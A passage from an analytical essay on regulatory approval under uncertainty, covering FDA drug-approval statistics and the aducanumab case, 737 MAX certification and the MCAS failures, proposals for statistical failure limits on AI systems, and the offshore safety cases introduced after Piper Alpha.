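| HIV/AIDS | 0.10 | 2.8% |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 1.3% |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 1.2% |

The published version gives ranges of 23.9 to 27.8 per cent for pancreatic cancer and 1.2 to 1.5 per cent for prostate cancer. By these estimates, the usual 2.5 per cent threshold is far too strict for pancreatic cancer and too lenient for prostate cancer. The pancreatic range is so high because going without an effective drug for that disease harms a patient about ten times as much as taking a useless one.

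These figures depend heavily on the assumption that half the candidates work. Montazerhodjat and Lo report that if 60 per cent of drugs for pancreatic cancer worked, the best threshold would rise to 51.2 per cent, and more than half of the useless drugs would pass. If only 20 per cent worked, as with the 1,000 drugs above, their formula gives about 7 per cent. The single figure of 0.07 is also crude, because a toxic cancer drug does more harm than a typical medicine. The model also leaves out the money that patients and insurers spend on drugs that do nothing.

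Still, the method helps people see where they disagree. A patient group that objects to the threshold for its disease can dispute the severity score, the side effects or the odds of success. Montazerhodjat and Lo suggest that a board of patients and others could advise on how much harm each type of error does, while FDA officials would still make the final decision.

### Missing drugs and harmful ones

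The FDA's records show which drugs it refused, but not the ones that companies never developed because testing cost too much. Peltzman tried to estimate that loss. New chemical entities (drugs with a formula that nobody had sold before) fell from an average of 41.5 a year in 1951–62 to 16.1 in 1963–70. He fitted a model to the years before the 1962 amendments that predicted the number of new drugs from the size of the markets for prescriptions and doctors' services. It predicted about 41 a year after 1962, so he attributed the whole fall to the law.

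Peltzman found little evidence that the fall in new drugs had mainly kept out useless ones. He reasoned that if exaggerated claims had misled doctors before 1962, demand for a new drug should have dropped once they had used it, but over four years it hardly did. He estimated that consumers lost benefits worth 300 to 400 million dollars a year, plus about 50 million from weaker price competition. Even on pessimistic assumptions about how many of the old drugs were ineffective, the law saved much less than that. He compared the net effect to a 5 to 10 per cent tax on all drug purchases.

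That study measures missing drugs rather than delay. In a companion study, Peltzman weighed the benefit of preventing an occasional disaster like thalidomide against the harm of delaying major advances, and concluded that including both made the loss larger. Seidman calls the comparison highly speculative because nobody knows how many disasters the law prevents or how many advances it delays.

Grabowski and colleagues object that Peltzman attributed the entire unexplained fall in new drugs to regulation. Companies might have used up the easy discoveries in the 1950s, or adopted more expensive safety tests as the science improved. The economist Stanley Lebergott argued that thalidomide had frightened doctors and companies so badly that new drugs would have declined even if the FDA had done nothing. But these explanations should apply to Britain too, and Peltzman cites figures showing that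 the United States had 1.13 times as many new drugs as Britain in 1960–61 but only 0.52 times as many in 1966–71. The amendments therefore probably caused a good part of the fall, though not all.

Peltzman's claim that few of the old drugs were useless is weaker. Seidman explains that doctors learn little about a drug from their own patients without a large controlled experiment, so steady demand for a drug might mean only that nobody had discovered it was useless. *The Political Demand for FDA's New Drug Approval Process*, a reply to Peltzman, argues that without the FDA to judge trials, cheap, poor ones would replace good ones.

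The opposite error happened with Vioxx, a painkiller that the FDA approved in 1999. It was gentler on the stomach than older drugs. But in a trial published in 2000 by its maker, Merck, patients taking Vioxx had several times as many heart attacks as patients taking naproxen, an older painkiller. Merck argued that naproxen protected the heart, while critics thought that Vioxx damaged it. The trial had no placebo group, so it could not show who was right. The FDA added the heart attack findings to the label in 2002 and left the drug on sale.

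In September 2004 a placebo-controlled trial showed that Vioxx roughly doubled the risk of heart attacks and strokes, and Merck withdrew it. David Graham, a safety officer at the FDA, and his colleagues estimated that the drug had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. Even then experts disagreed, and in February 2005 an advisory committee voted 17 to 15 that Vioxx could return to the market, though Merck never brought it back. Vioxx did relieve pain, so a stricter test of effectiveness would not have kept it off the market. Larger and longer safety trials might have, but they would also have added to the costs that Peltzman measured.

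### Aducanumab

Aducanumab is an antibody that clears clumps of a protein called amyloid from the brain. Many researchers believed that these clumps cause Alzheimer's disease, which no existing treatment slowed. Biogen, the drug's developer, ran two identically designed phase 3 trials, EMERGE and ENGAGE, each with about 1,640 people in the early stages of the disease. In March 2019 it stopped both because an interim analysis suggested that neither would succeed.

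Seven months later Biogen announced that EMERGE was positive once further data were included. Patients on the high dose had declined 22 per cent less than patients on placebo. In ENGAGE, patients on the high dose had done slightly worse than those on placebo.

Biogen blamed the conflict on the dose. Midway through the trials it had raised the maximum dose for people with APOE4, a gene variant that increases the risk of Alzheimer's, and fewer ENGAGE patients had received the full dose for long enough. According to Alzforum's *Aducanumab Still Needs to Prove Itself, Researchers Say*, the ENGAGE patients who received the most did about as well as those in EMERGE. But Biogen chose this group after seeing the results, and a company that looks at enough groups will usually find one where its drug seems to work.

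FDA staff disagreed with one another about aducanumab. Pink Sheet's *Biogen’s Aducanumab Falls Hard At Panel Review* reports that the agency's Office of Neuroscience strongly supported the drug and had helped Biogen prepare its case. Tristan Massie, the agency's statistician, saw "no compelling, substantial evidence of treatment effect or disease slowing" and called for another trial (RAPS's *Adcomm gives big thumbs down to aducanumab*).

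The main question before the advisory committee on 6 November 2020 was whether EMERGE could reasonably serve as primary evidence that the drug worked, given ENGAGE and the other data. Alzheimer Europe's *FDA Advisory Committee does not recommend approval of Aducanumab* records no votes in favour, ten against and one uncertain. Five members accepted that the drug affected the biology of the disease, and six were uncertain. Some members accused the FDA of bias in how it had presented the analyses, according to BioCentury's *Aducanumab panel criticizes FDA as it rebukes Alzheimer’s candidate* (2020). The FDA had put Massie's slides on its website, but a speaker from the National Center for Health Research, an advocacy group, complained that nobody had presented them at the meeting.

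Alzforum's *Advisory Committee Again Urges FDA to Vote No on Aducanumab* summarises an editorial in which committee members later set out their statistical objection. EMERGE had a p-value of 0.01, meaning that a useless drug would produce a difference at least that large about one time in a hundred. But counting only the better of two trials gives a useless drug two chances to succeed by luck, so the corrected p-value was above 0.02. The FDA's earlier approvals based on a single trial typically had p-values below 0.01. The looser threshold that Montazerhodjat and Lo calculated for Alzheimer's would not have resolved this dispute, because the experts disagreed about whether the FDA could set ENGAGE aside.

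On 7 June 2021 the FDA granted aducanumab accelerated approval, using the removal of amyloid as a surrogate measure. It gave Biogen until 2030 to complete a trial to confirm that patients benefited. The agency had not asked its advisory committee whether removing amyloid was likely to predict a benefit. Three committee members resigned in protest. One of them, the Harvard professor Aaron Kesselheim, called the approval probably the worst such decision in recent American history.

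Few patients took the drug. Biogen initially charged about $56,000 a year, and brain scans during the trials had shown swelling in about a third of patients on the high dose, mostly without symptoms. Several large hospitals refused to offer it. In April 2022 Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, limited coverage to patients in clinical trials. Biogen announced in January 2024 that it would stop selling aducanumab and end the confirmatory trial, so the conflict between the EMERGE and ENGAGE results will remain unresolved. By then the FDA had approved a similar antibody, Leqembi, after a clearly positive trial and a favourable committee vote. Pink Sheet reports that the agency saw those data as vindicating its approach. The data support the idea that removing amyloid can help patients, but they do not show that aducanumab did.

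Although the approval system left experts divided over aducanumab, it helped others learn from their disagreement. Biogen had to pay for two large trials, without which the experts could have argued only about theory. Because the FDA published Massie's analysis and held the vote in public, hospitals and Medicare could judge the evidence for themselves. The law still let FDA officials overrule both their statistician and every outside expert who voted.

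### Fewer committees and fewer trials

The FDA has since moved away from committee votes on individual drugs. George Tidmarsh, then head of its drug centre, said in September 2025 that he wanted to stop holding them because he thought them unnecessary. That summer, the agency had begun publishing its rejection letters to drug makers. These make refusals easier to understand but would not have helped with aducanumab, where the controversial decision was an approval. A committee also brings out objections before the agency decides, when they can still change the result.

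In February 2026 the FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, and his deputy, Vinay Prasad, announced that the agency would normally require one main trial instead of two. Prasad and Makary (2026), in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval*, still want confirmatory evidence, such as laboratory work on how the drug acts or results in a related disease. Congress had allowed approval based on one trial and confirmatory evidence since 1997. BioPharm International (2026) quotes an expert who expects no change for cancer and rare diseases, where the FDA already accepted single trials, so the change will mainly affect drugs for common conditions. Later that month the agency issued draft guidance for treatments tailored to individual patients with rare diseases, under what Arnold & Porter's *FDA Advances a “Plausible Mechanism” Framework for Rare Disease Drug Development* (2026) calls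 a "plausible mechanism framework".

Prasad and Makary accept that a second trial cuts the chance of approving an inert substance from 250 in 10,000 to 6 in 10,000. But they argue that modern companies do not test substances at random, because companies now understand the biology much better than they did in 1962. In the earlier example, this would mean that more of the 1,000 drugs work. If half did, a single trial would lead to 400 correct approvals and 12 or 13 false ones, so only about 3 per cent of approved drugs would be useless. They also argue that two badly designed trials can share the same flaw, and that each trial costs $30 million to $150 million.

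Makary has said that one well-designed trial can have the same statistical power as two, according to RAPS's *This Week at FDA*. This is correct if the single trial is as large as the two together. The FDA could then require a significance level of 0.0625 per cent, which is as strict as requiring two trials, and approve about 154 of the 200 effective drugs instead of 128. But Prasad and Makary do not propose a stricter threshold. Without one, the new default removes most of the protection against approving ineffective drugs by chance and relies on confirmatory evidence to replace it.

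They say the FDA may still demand a second trial when a drug's mechanism is vague, when the trial is flawed or when it measures only a surrogate or short-term outcome. Al-Faruque (2026) reports in *Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs* that former FDA officials raised concerns about how the agency had developed and announced the policy. A single trial could have missed the conflicting evidence on aducanumab. EMERGE measured patients' actual decline over 18 months, and the removal of amyloid could have counted as confirmatory evidence. If Biogen had run only EMERGE, the FDA would have had a positive trial and a plausible mechanism, without the contradictory result from ENGAGE.

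## Aircraft certification and the Boeing 737 MAX

The most serious failures in an airliner should be so rare that none occurs during testing, so an aircraft maker cannot measure safety the way a drug company measures benefit, by testing its product on thousands of patients. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) therefore certifies airliners largely through engineering analysis, and it lets the manufacturer's own staff do much of the checking.

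The main rule for an airliner's systems is section 25.1309 of the federal aviation regulations. The manufacturer lists the ways each system could fail and works out what each failure would do to the aircraft and the people on board. It then assigns the failure to a severity class, which determines how probable the failure may be. These limits come from FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the agency's guidance on the rule:

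| Severity class | Effect of the failure | Highest average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins or slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Significantly smaller safety margins or significantly more work for the crew, possibly with injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people, or a crew too overloaded to do its job reliably | 1 in 10 million |
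| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion |

There must also be no single fault that can cause a catastrophic failure. Under the FAA's *AC 25.1309-1A* (1988), the guidance in force until 2024, designers already had to assume that any single part could fail on any flight, however improbable the failure.

British regulators worked out the one-in-a-billion figure in the 1960s for Concorde, the supersonic airliner. They put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and roughly estimated that 10 per cent of these came from the design of aircraft systems. Concorde's systems should therefore cause less than one severe accident in 10 million hours. Adding up the probabilities of every possible catastrophic failure proved impractical, so the regulators assumed that there were no more than 100 and gave each an equal share of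 the total, which came to one in a billion flight hours.

So the number rests on a rough estimate and a convenient assumption. The FAA keeps it because aircraft designed this way have had an acceptable safety record. It also warns that a calculated probability below one in a billion is not enough if experience suggests the failure can happen. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, consider the target reasonable. If 1,000 aircraft fly for 30 years, a system that just meets the target has about a one-in-ten chance of failing catastrophically at least once across the fleet, and each aircraft has many such systems.

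### Why testing cannot prove the target

Suppose engineers run a system for *n* hours without a failure. If the true probability of failure is *p* per hour, the chance of this is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which is close to e^(−*pn*) when *p* is small. It falls to 5 per cent when *pn* is about 3, so the engineers can be 95 per cent confident only that *p* is below 3/*n*. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the same rule to surgeons. After 300 operations without a disaster, a surgeon can rule out only a risk above 1 per cent.

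3/*n* equals one in a billion when *n* is three billion hours. One aircraft flying day and night would need more than 340,000 years to fly that long. The fleet of 1,000 airliners in Littlewood and Strigini's example would need about 900 years, and longer if one failure occurred.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli consider a stricter target of one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. At that rate, engineers testing a single unit would wait 1.14 million years on average for the first failure. With 10,000 units they would wait 114 years, and the paper notes that budgets rarely allow more than ten units.

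Butler and Finelli also considered whether engineers could save time by fixing faults as tests reveal them and extrapolating the improvement. They used data from six experimental programs and assumed that each would keep improving at the same rate. In one program, engineers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target, and finding the last of them would take about 340,000 years.

As Littlewood and Strigini explain, the faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear early, and engineers remove them. The remaining faults each appear very rarely. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running. Each repair can also introduce a new fault. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that nobody had a way to show that complex software was this reliable.

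Littlewood and Strigini stood by that conclusion two decades later in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011). They wrote that faster computers have made very long simulated tests feasible, but engineers then have to trust the simulator and the program that judges whether each answer is correct.

### Redundancy, design process and service history

Regulators rely heavily on redundancy instead. If a sensor fails once in 100,000 hours, and a second, independent sensor is equally reliable, the chance that both fail in the same hour is one in 10 billion. Engineers can test for a failure rate of one in 100,000 hours, then multiply the two sensors' rates to show that the pair meets the target.

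This does not work if both sensors can fail for the same reason, and it works especially badly for software, because two computers running the same program have the same bugs. Manufacturers can have separate teams write separate programs, but Butler and Finelli argue that no feasible experiment could show that such programs fail independently at these very low rates. A backup may also have already failed without anyone noticing. The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), the latest amendment to the rule, set new limits on pairs of failures that could cause a catastrophe when one of them can stay hidden for more than one flight.

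For complex systems, regulators also examine the design process. The manufacturer writes down every requirement, checks that the requirements are complete and correct, and verifies that the design meets them. The more severe a failure would be, the more rigorous this work must be. The DO-178 standard sets out the process for software. Littlewood and Strigini object that following good practice does not guarantee a reliable result, and that the industry has collected little hard evidence of how much it helps. *Design for Validation* reports that Britain's aviation regulator certified the Airbus A320, which depended on computers to fly, even though the regulator's head of avionics admitted that it could not fully verify the software.

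Manufacturers can also cite the service history of similar systems on earlier aircraft. This is good evidence for an unchanged part used in the same way, but much weaker once the part has a new function.

*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) repeats a claim from 2011 that nobody has attributed a commercial crash to a failure of software developed and certified under DO-178. The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes do not contradict this, because the software did what Boeing had specified and the mistake was in the specification.

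### One sensor and four seconds

Boeing launched the 737 MAX in 2011 to compete with a more fuel-efficient version of the A320. The MAX was an update of an airliner the FAA had first certified in 1967, and airlines wanted their 737 pilots to be able to fly it without expensive simulator training. Boeing promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required that training.

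The MAX had larger engines, mounted further forward and higher, which tended to push the nose up in some manoeuvres. To make it handle like older 737s, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. MCAS activated when a vane on the fuselage indicated that the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air. The aircraft had two vanes, but MCAS used only one on any flight.

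In the original design, MCAS also needed a high g-force reading before it could act, and it could move the stabiliser by only 0.6 degrees. In 2016 Boeing extended it to low speeds, removed the g-force condition and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. If the pilot corrected the movement and the vane still gave a high reading, MCAS acted again.

Boeing classed an unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight as "major". A major failure is allowed to happen up to once in 100,000 flight hours, and the strict ban on single faults does not apply to it. Had Boeing classed the failure as catastrophic, a design that relied on one vane could not have passed. The 1988 guidance also advised that no single failure should significantly reduce a crew's ability to cope, and a faulty vane could do that even under Boeing's own rating.

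The "major" rating depended on Boeing's assumption that pilots would recognise the problem and respond within about four seconds, which was consistent with FAA guidance. The US National Transportation Safety Board later found that Boeing's simulator tests of pilots' responses did not include the other alarms that a faulty vane would set off.

Some people at Boeing had reasons to doubt the design. In 2012 a company test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation in a simulator and described the result as catastrophic. Boeing did not tell the FAA, so the agency could not weigh this result against the assumption that pilots would respond within four seconds. In 2015 a Boeing engineer asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single vane.

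The FAA also relied on Boeing to check Boeing's work. Under a system called Organization Designation Authorization, about 1,500 Boeing employees assessed compliance on the FAA's behalf, and an FAA office of about 45 people oversaw them. By November 2016, according to the transport department's inspector general, the FAA had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans for the MAX. The FAA had good reason to delegate, because Boeing's engineers knew the aircraft far better than officials did and the FAA could not hire enough specialists to repeat their work. But Boeing paid these employees, and it would lose money if they delayed the aircraft. The FAA certified the MAX in March 2017.

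### Two crashes

On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. A badly calibrated vane was reading about 21 degrees too high. The pilots countered MCAS more than 20 times before they lost control. They did not know MCAS existed, because the FAA had agreed to let Boeing leave it out of the pilots' manual. Another crew had recovered from the same fault in the same aircraft the day before by switching off the stabiliser's motor, but Boeing could not count on every crew to do so.

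On 7 November the FAA ordered airlines to give pilots instructions for handling a runaway stabiliser. In December its staff estimated that without a fix to MCAS there would be about 15 more fatal accidents over the life of the fleet. They assumed that the fleet would grow to 4,800 aircraft and that one crew in 100 would fail to respond correctly. If those aircraft flew for 45 years, at the hours per year implied by Littlewood and Strigini's example, 15 accidents would mean about one every 50 million hours, some 20 times the rate allowed for a catastrophic failure. The FAA still let the MAX fly while Boeing rewrote the software.

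On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed shortly after takeoff from Addis Ababa, killing all 157 people on board. Another angle-of-attack vane had given a false reading. The crew switched off the stabiliser's motor but could not move the stabiliser by hand because the plane was flying too fast. When they restored the power, MCAS pushed the nose down again.

Airlines were then flying about 387 MAXs. Even if all of them had flown since the first delivery in May 2017, they would have logged only about 2.4 million hours. If unwanted MCAS activations had caused crashes at the limit of one per billion flight hours, the chance of two crashes in that time would have been about three in a million. Less than two years of service therefore showed that the MAX missed a target that Boeing could never have confirmed by testing.

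The Chinese and Indonesian regulators grounded the MAX on 11 March. Singapore, Australia, Britain and the European Union followed on 12 March, while the FAA still maintained that it had no basis for a grounding. Canada grounded the aircraft on 13 March, citing satellite data that showed similarities between the two flights, and the United States followed a few hours later.

The regulators that acted first had little evidence about the cause of the second crash. They put the burden of proof on Boeing and grounded the aircraft until someone could show it was safe. The FAA waited for evidence linking the two crashes, even though it had its own unpublished estimate that more crashes would follow.

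### The inquiries and the 2020 law

The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign regulators, reported in October 2019 that Boeing had not evaluated MCAS as a complete function in its certification documents. The panel found that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge independently whether Boeing's checks were adequate. A single safety case for MCAS might have revealed how much depended on the pilots' reactions. The panel also found signs that Boeing had put undue pressure on employees who were checking its work for the FAA.

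In September 2020, after an 18-month investigation, the Democratic majority on the House transport committee blamed the two 737 MAX crashes on faulty technical assumptions by Boeing's engineers, a lack of openness among its managers and grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA. Boeing and the FAA maintained that the MAX had complied with the regulations. The committee replied that the regulations needed repair if a compliant model could crash twice in five months.

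In January 2020, an advisory committee appointed by the transport secretary had instead considered the certification process effective and thought that certifying the MAX as an entirely new aircraft would not have made it safer. Its view of delegation was reasonable, because FAA engineers might also have accepted the four-second assumption, which their own agency's guidance allowed. But they could not question test results that Boeing had never shown them. The evidence therefore supports forcing manufacturers to disclose more, but gives much weaker support for ending delegation.

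Congress took roughly this approach in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information to the FAA and may not interfere with employees who act on the agency's behalf. The FAA must approve those employees individually. It must also review the assumptions about how pilots will behave before it delegates the safety assessment of a critical system.

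By then the FAA had allowed the MAX to fly again, after Boeing changed MCAS to compare both vanes and to act only once each time they showed a high reading. Reforming the general rules took longer. In August 2024 the FAA issued guidance, as Congress had instructed, that emphasises clearly documenting failure modes and how quickly pilots respond to them. The accompanying rule revised safety criteria from 1970 and brought them closer to Europe's.

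The FAA still delegates some certification work to Boeing. After the crashes, it stopped letting Boeing issue the airworthiness certificate that each new MAX needs before delivery. It kept that restriction after a panel blew off an Alaska Airlines MAX in January 2024. That was a manufacturing failure, which better analysis of the design would not have prevented. In September 2025, the FAA allowed Boeing to issue some of the certificates again.

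### Machine learning in aviation

Machine learning makes certification harder because a neural network's behaviour depends on internal numbers set by training on data, rather than on rules engineers write line by line. A reviewer therefore cannot trace each requirement to a piece of code, which DO-178 calls for. Researchers can mathematically prove how very small networks behave. Levy and Perl describe a collision-avoidance network of about 300 neurons that was checked this way, but the method becomes impractical beyond a few thousand neurons.

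The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is introducing AI rules in stages, starting with systems that have little authority. Barr and Imroz (2025), in *A cross-regional review of AI safety regulations in the commercial aviation industry*, trace this work from a roadmap in February 2020. EASA published its first usable guidance in December 2021, for "Level 1" systems, which assist a person. A February 2023 draft added "Level 2" systems, in which people and machines work together. For 2028, EASA planned guidance on fully autonomous "Level 3" systems.

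In November 2025 EASA proposed its first detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, covering the first two levels, and consulted on them into early 2026. The specifications adapt the design-process checks for ordinary software, so a developer has to justify how it chose the training data and how it trained and tested the network. Littlewood and Strigini's objection that a good process does not establish a failure rate also applies to these checks.

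Starting with the lower levels limits the damage a faulty network can do because a person can step in, but Boeing also relied on pilots to step in on the 737 MAX. A certifier of a Level 2 system would therefore need evidence of how quickly ordinary pilots notice a wrong output when other alarms are sounding, and what they do next.

### A statistical failure limit for AI

Levy and Perl, of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, want to apply aviation's numerical limits on failure to AI systems in general. They note that the EU's AI Act and similar frameworks require developers to manage risk without specifying how much is acceptable. Under their proposal, a public authority first sets a maximum probability of failure and defines the conditions in which the system must meet it. The developer then runs a statistical test, and the system passes only if the upper bound on its failure rate is within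 the limit. The authority has to make the value judgement about acceptable risk openly, before anyone sees the test results.

Their example is a car's emergency braking system, which must recognise pedestrians in camera images. They apply aviation's limit of one failure in a billion hours. The test takes images that the network has classified correctly and makes many slightly altered copies of each, for example with glare, a scratched lens or electronic noise. For every copy, it records the network's confidence in the highest-scoring wrong answer. If these scores follow a bell curve, the tester can calculate how often a wrong answer would score highest overall, even if this never happens in the test.

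The calculation can replace billions of trials only if the bell curve remains accurate far beyond the recorded scores. An event with a probability of one in a billion lies about six standard deviations from the average. In one check on a language model, where researchers could count every case, the estimate differed from the true value by 0.17 percentage points. Levy and Perl consider this highly accurate, and for many purposes it is, but the error is more than a million times larger than a probability of one in a billion.

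The scheme also needs enough images to represent everything the car might meet. Levy and Perl propose to calculate the number in advance with Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how far a sample average can be from the true average. They do not give the result for their example. For a limit of one in a billion and 99 per cent confidence, the formula requires about 2.3 billion billion images, even if the measured failure rate is zero. A computer that handled a million images a second would take more than 70,000 years to process them.

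Even that assumes a limit of one in a billion per image, whereas Levy and Perl set theirs per hour. A camera taking ten images a second takes 36,000 an hour. If each misread image counted as a failure, the limit per image would have to be 36,000 times stricter. A car may still brake after misreading one image, so the true requirement is probably looser, but the developer would have to show by how much.

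Levy and Perl admit several of the obstacles. Industry has not adopted their tools or tested them over decades, as it has with DO-178. Hoeffding's inequality is so conservative that using it could mean rejecting systems that are safe enough. Random sampling can miss a narrow set of inputs on which the network fails badly, which would make the certificate wrong. The certificate also does not cover deliberate attacks or conditions outside the ones the authority defined, and the authority might define those conditions badly.

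Language models pose further problems. When researchers introduced random typing errors into a model's input, the scores often did not follow a bell curve, which the method requires for a formal guarantee. The alternative is to check every possible case, which is currently infeasible for large networks. Levy and Perl also cite research in which small changes to the format of a harmful request made leading models switch between refusing and complying 5 to 20 per cent of the time. Even a simple test would show a regulator that such a model does not meet a one-in-a-billion limit.

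A regulator could instead choose a limit that developers can actually test. By the 3/*n* rule, three million independent trials without a failure would support a claim that the failure rate is at most one in a million, provided that the trials resemble real use. Littlewood and Strigini suggested something similar in 2011 for systems whose targets nobody can verify. They said society could refuse to use such a system, use it with limited confidence, or accept a weaker target, at least in its early years. They thought accepting a weaker target would rightly make the decision a political one about acceptable risk, instead of claiming more than the technical evidence can prove.

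## Safety cases after Piper Alpha and the Nimrod crash

The FAA can write one set of rules for airliners because airlines fly hundreds of copies of the same few designs. Oil platforms vary much more. Even two that look alike usually have different equipment, so a rule that prevents the worst accident on one may do little for the other. Britain therefore makes each operator write a safety case arguing that its platform is acceptably safe, and the operator may not run the platform until the regulator accepts the case.

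### The Piper Alpha fire

Piper Alpha was an oil and gas platform in the North Sea, run by the American company Occidental. On 6 July 1988 the day shift removed a safety valve from a pump for maintenance. That night another pump stopped, and the night shift tried to restart the first one without knowing its valve was missing. This account comes from an MP's summary of the inquiry's explanation in Hansard (1990), the official record of Parliament.

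Gas escaped and exploded, wrecking the control room. The fire then burst the pipelines that linked Piper Alpha to other platforms. Loss Prevention Bulletin, a journal for chemical engineers, reports flames about 200 metres high. Many of the crew waited in the living quarters for helicopters that could not land because of the smoke. The disaster killed 167 men, and 61 survived.

A week later the government appointed Lord Cullen, a Scottish judge, to hold a public inquiry. He had little physical evidence, and none of the platform's senior managers had survived. In his November 1990 report, he blamed Occidental's training and safety procedures, according to the Los Angeles Times (1990). The company had a permit system so that each shift would know which equipment was out of use, but it failed on the night of the fire.

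The Department of Energy, which also promoted oil production, had regulated Piper Alpha through detailed rules and inspections. One of its inspectors visited the platform a few weeks before the fire and found little wrong. Cullen thought these inspections were superficial. An inspector with a list of required equipment could check the fire pumps but was unlikely to discover that one shift did not know what the previous shift had done.

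Cullen recommended that operators be required to show that they had found and controlled the major dangers on their own platforms. Britain already required something similar of nuclear plants and large chemical sites. Peter Wilkinson, who regulated the industry from 1991 to 2001 and later defended safety cases against their critics, points out that Cullen also recommended keeping some detailed rules.

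The government accepted all of Cullen's recommendations and moved offshore safety to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the general workplace regulator. The new regulations took effect in May 1993. After November 1995 it was illegal to operate a platform or drilling rig in British waters without a safety case that HSE had accepted, so the operator bore the burden of proof.

### The parts of a safety case

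*Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) traces the structure of a safety case to Stephen Toulmin, a British philosopher who analysed everyday arguments in the 1950s. The writer of a safety case makes a claim about the system and breaks it into sub-claims until evidence, such as test results or failure records, can support each one directly. The argument explains why the evidence supports the sub-claims and why the sub-claims together support the main claim. The context defines the terms and states the conditions in which the claim is supposed to hold. Because the argument is never proof, the writer should also state any circumstances in which the claim could be false.

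Here is a small invented case for one danger on a platform with 100 people aboard:

| Part | What the operator writes | Where a reviewer might attack |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The risk to the crew from gas fires in the compressor room is as low as reasonably practicable | Could a fire elsewhere spread to the compressor room? |
| Context | Normal production, with equipment as in the current drawings | What happens during maintenance, when a pump has parts missing? |
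| Sub-claim and evidence | A leak catches fire at most once in 100 years, according to records from similar platforms | Are those platforms as old as this one, and did their crews report every leak? |
| Sub-claim and evidence | Automatic valves then cut off the gas, and monthly tests show that they fail at most 1 time in 20 | Do the tests resemble a real emergency? |
| Sub-claim and evidence | If the valves fail, the fire kills at most 20 people, according to a smoke model and timed drills | Did the drills assume that every staircase was usable? |
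| Argument | Multiply the three figures, then show that no further precaution is worth its cost | Are the figures independent of one another? |
| Stated doubt | Nobody has tested the valves after an explosion | What will the operator do about this, and by when? |

The operator's figures give one uncontrolled fire in 2,000 years, or an average of 0.01 deaths a year. But a gas fire may begin with an explosion, which could jam the valves or cut the cables that control them. The monthly tests would never show this, because the engineers run them on an undamaged platform. If the valves fail half the time after an explosion, and most of these fires begin with one, an uncontrolled fire would happen about once every 200 years, causing an average of about 0.1 deaths a year.

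Real safety cases run to hundreds of pages, and a reviewer can easily miss a weak step like this one. Hawkins recommends separating the reasons why the risk is low from the reasons for trusting the evidence. A certificate for the laboratory that tested the valves is a reason to trust the tests, but it does nothing to stop a fire, and too many documents of this kind can make the main argument hard to find. He also recommends marking the claims that depend on the crew, such as that each shift tells the next which pumps are out of use, so that the people running the platform can see what they must do for the case to hold.

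### "As low as reasonably practicable"

British law requires operators to reduce the risk from major accidents until it is as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). In the leading case, *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), a miner had died when part of an unsupported roadway fell on him. The Court of Appeal held that an employer must compare the risk with the money, time and trouble needed to avert it, and may leave out a precaution only if these are grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

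ALARP is stricter than ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which rejects any precaution that costs more than its benefit. Under ALARP, an operator would usually have to pay for a precaution that costs twice its benefit. The law does not fix the ratio at which a cost becomes grossly disproportionate, and regulators expect a higher ratio where the risk is greater. They also treat some risks as intolerable whatever it costs to reduce them. For workers, the usual limit is a 1 in 1,000 chance of death per year.

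Suppose the operator in the example values preventing one death at £2 million and could build a blast wall for £4 million that would prevent 90 per cent of the deaths over 20 years. If the valves fail 1 time in 20, the wall prevents 0.18 deaths, worth £360,000. The wall costs about 11 times its benefit, and the operator has a good argument for leaving it out. If the valves fail half the time, the wall prevents 1.8 deaths, worth £3.6 million. The cost is 1.1 times the benefit, so the operator has to build it.

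### How the regulator handles a disputed step

The operator and the reviewer in this example disagree about how often the valves fail after an explosion, and the safety case shows them both that the decision about the wall depends on this failure rate. They can test the valves under more realistic conditions, or the operator can build the wall, which would make the rate matter much less. If each had given only an overall verdict of "safe" or "unsafe", no one would have known to investigate the valves.

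HSE describes in *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995) how it sent operators such objections in "Issue Notes" ranked by severity. By March 1995 it had sent 13 notes on matters that an operator had to resolve before HSE would accept the safety case, and 575 on matters that might prevent acceptance. Operators had resolved most of the serious ones by then, in some cases by installing new equipment or better protecting escape routes from fire. In a sample of the notes, almost 45 per cent concerned engineering, 40 per cent the analysis of hazards and risks, and the rest management.

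This procedure cannot expose a disagreement about a danger that nobody has written down. It also involves few people. Operators seldom publish their safety cases, and Habli, Alexander and Hawkins list this in *Safety Cases* as one obstacle to studying them. Outside experts therefore cannot join the debate as they did with aducanumab, when the FDA published its statistician's objections. Even the workers at risk often knew little about safety cases. Of 1,102 people surveyed on their way to offshore installations, almost a quarter thought that a safety case was a set of instructions from HSE to the company.

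### The loss of Nimrod XV230

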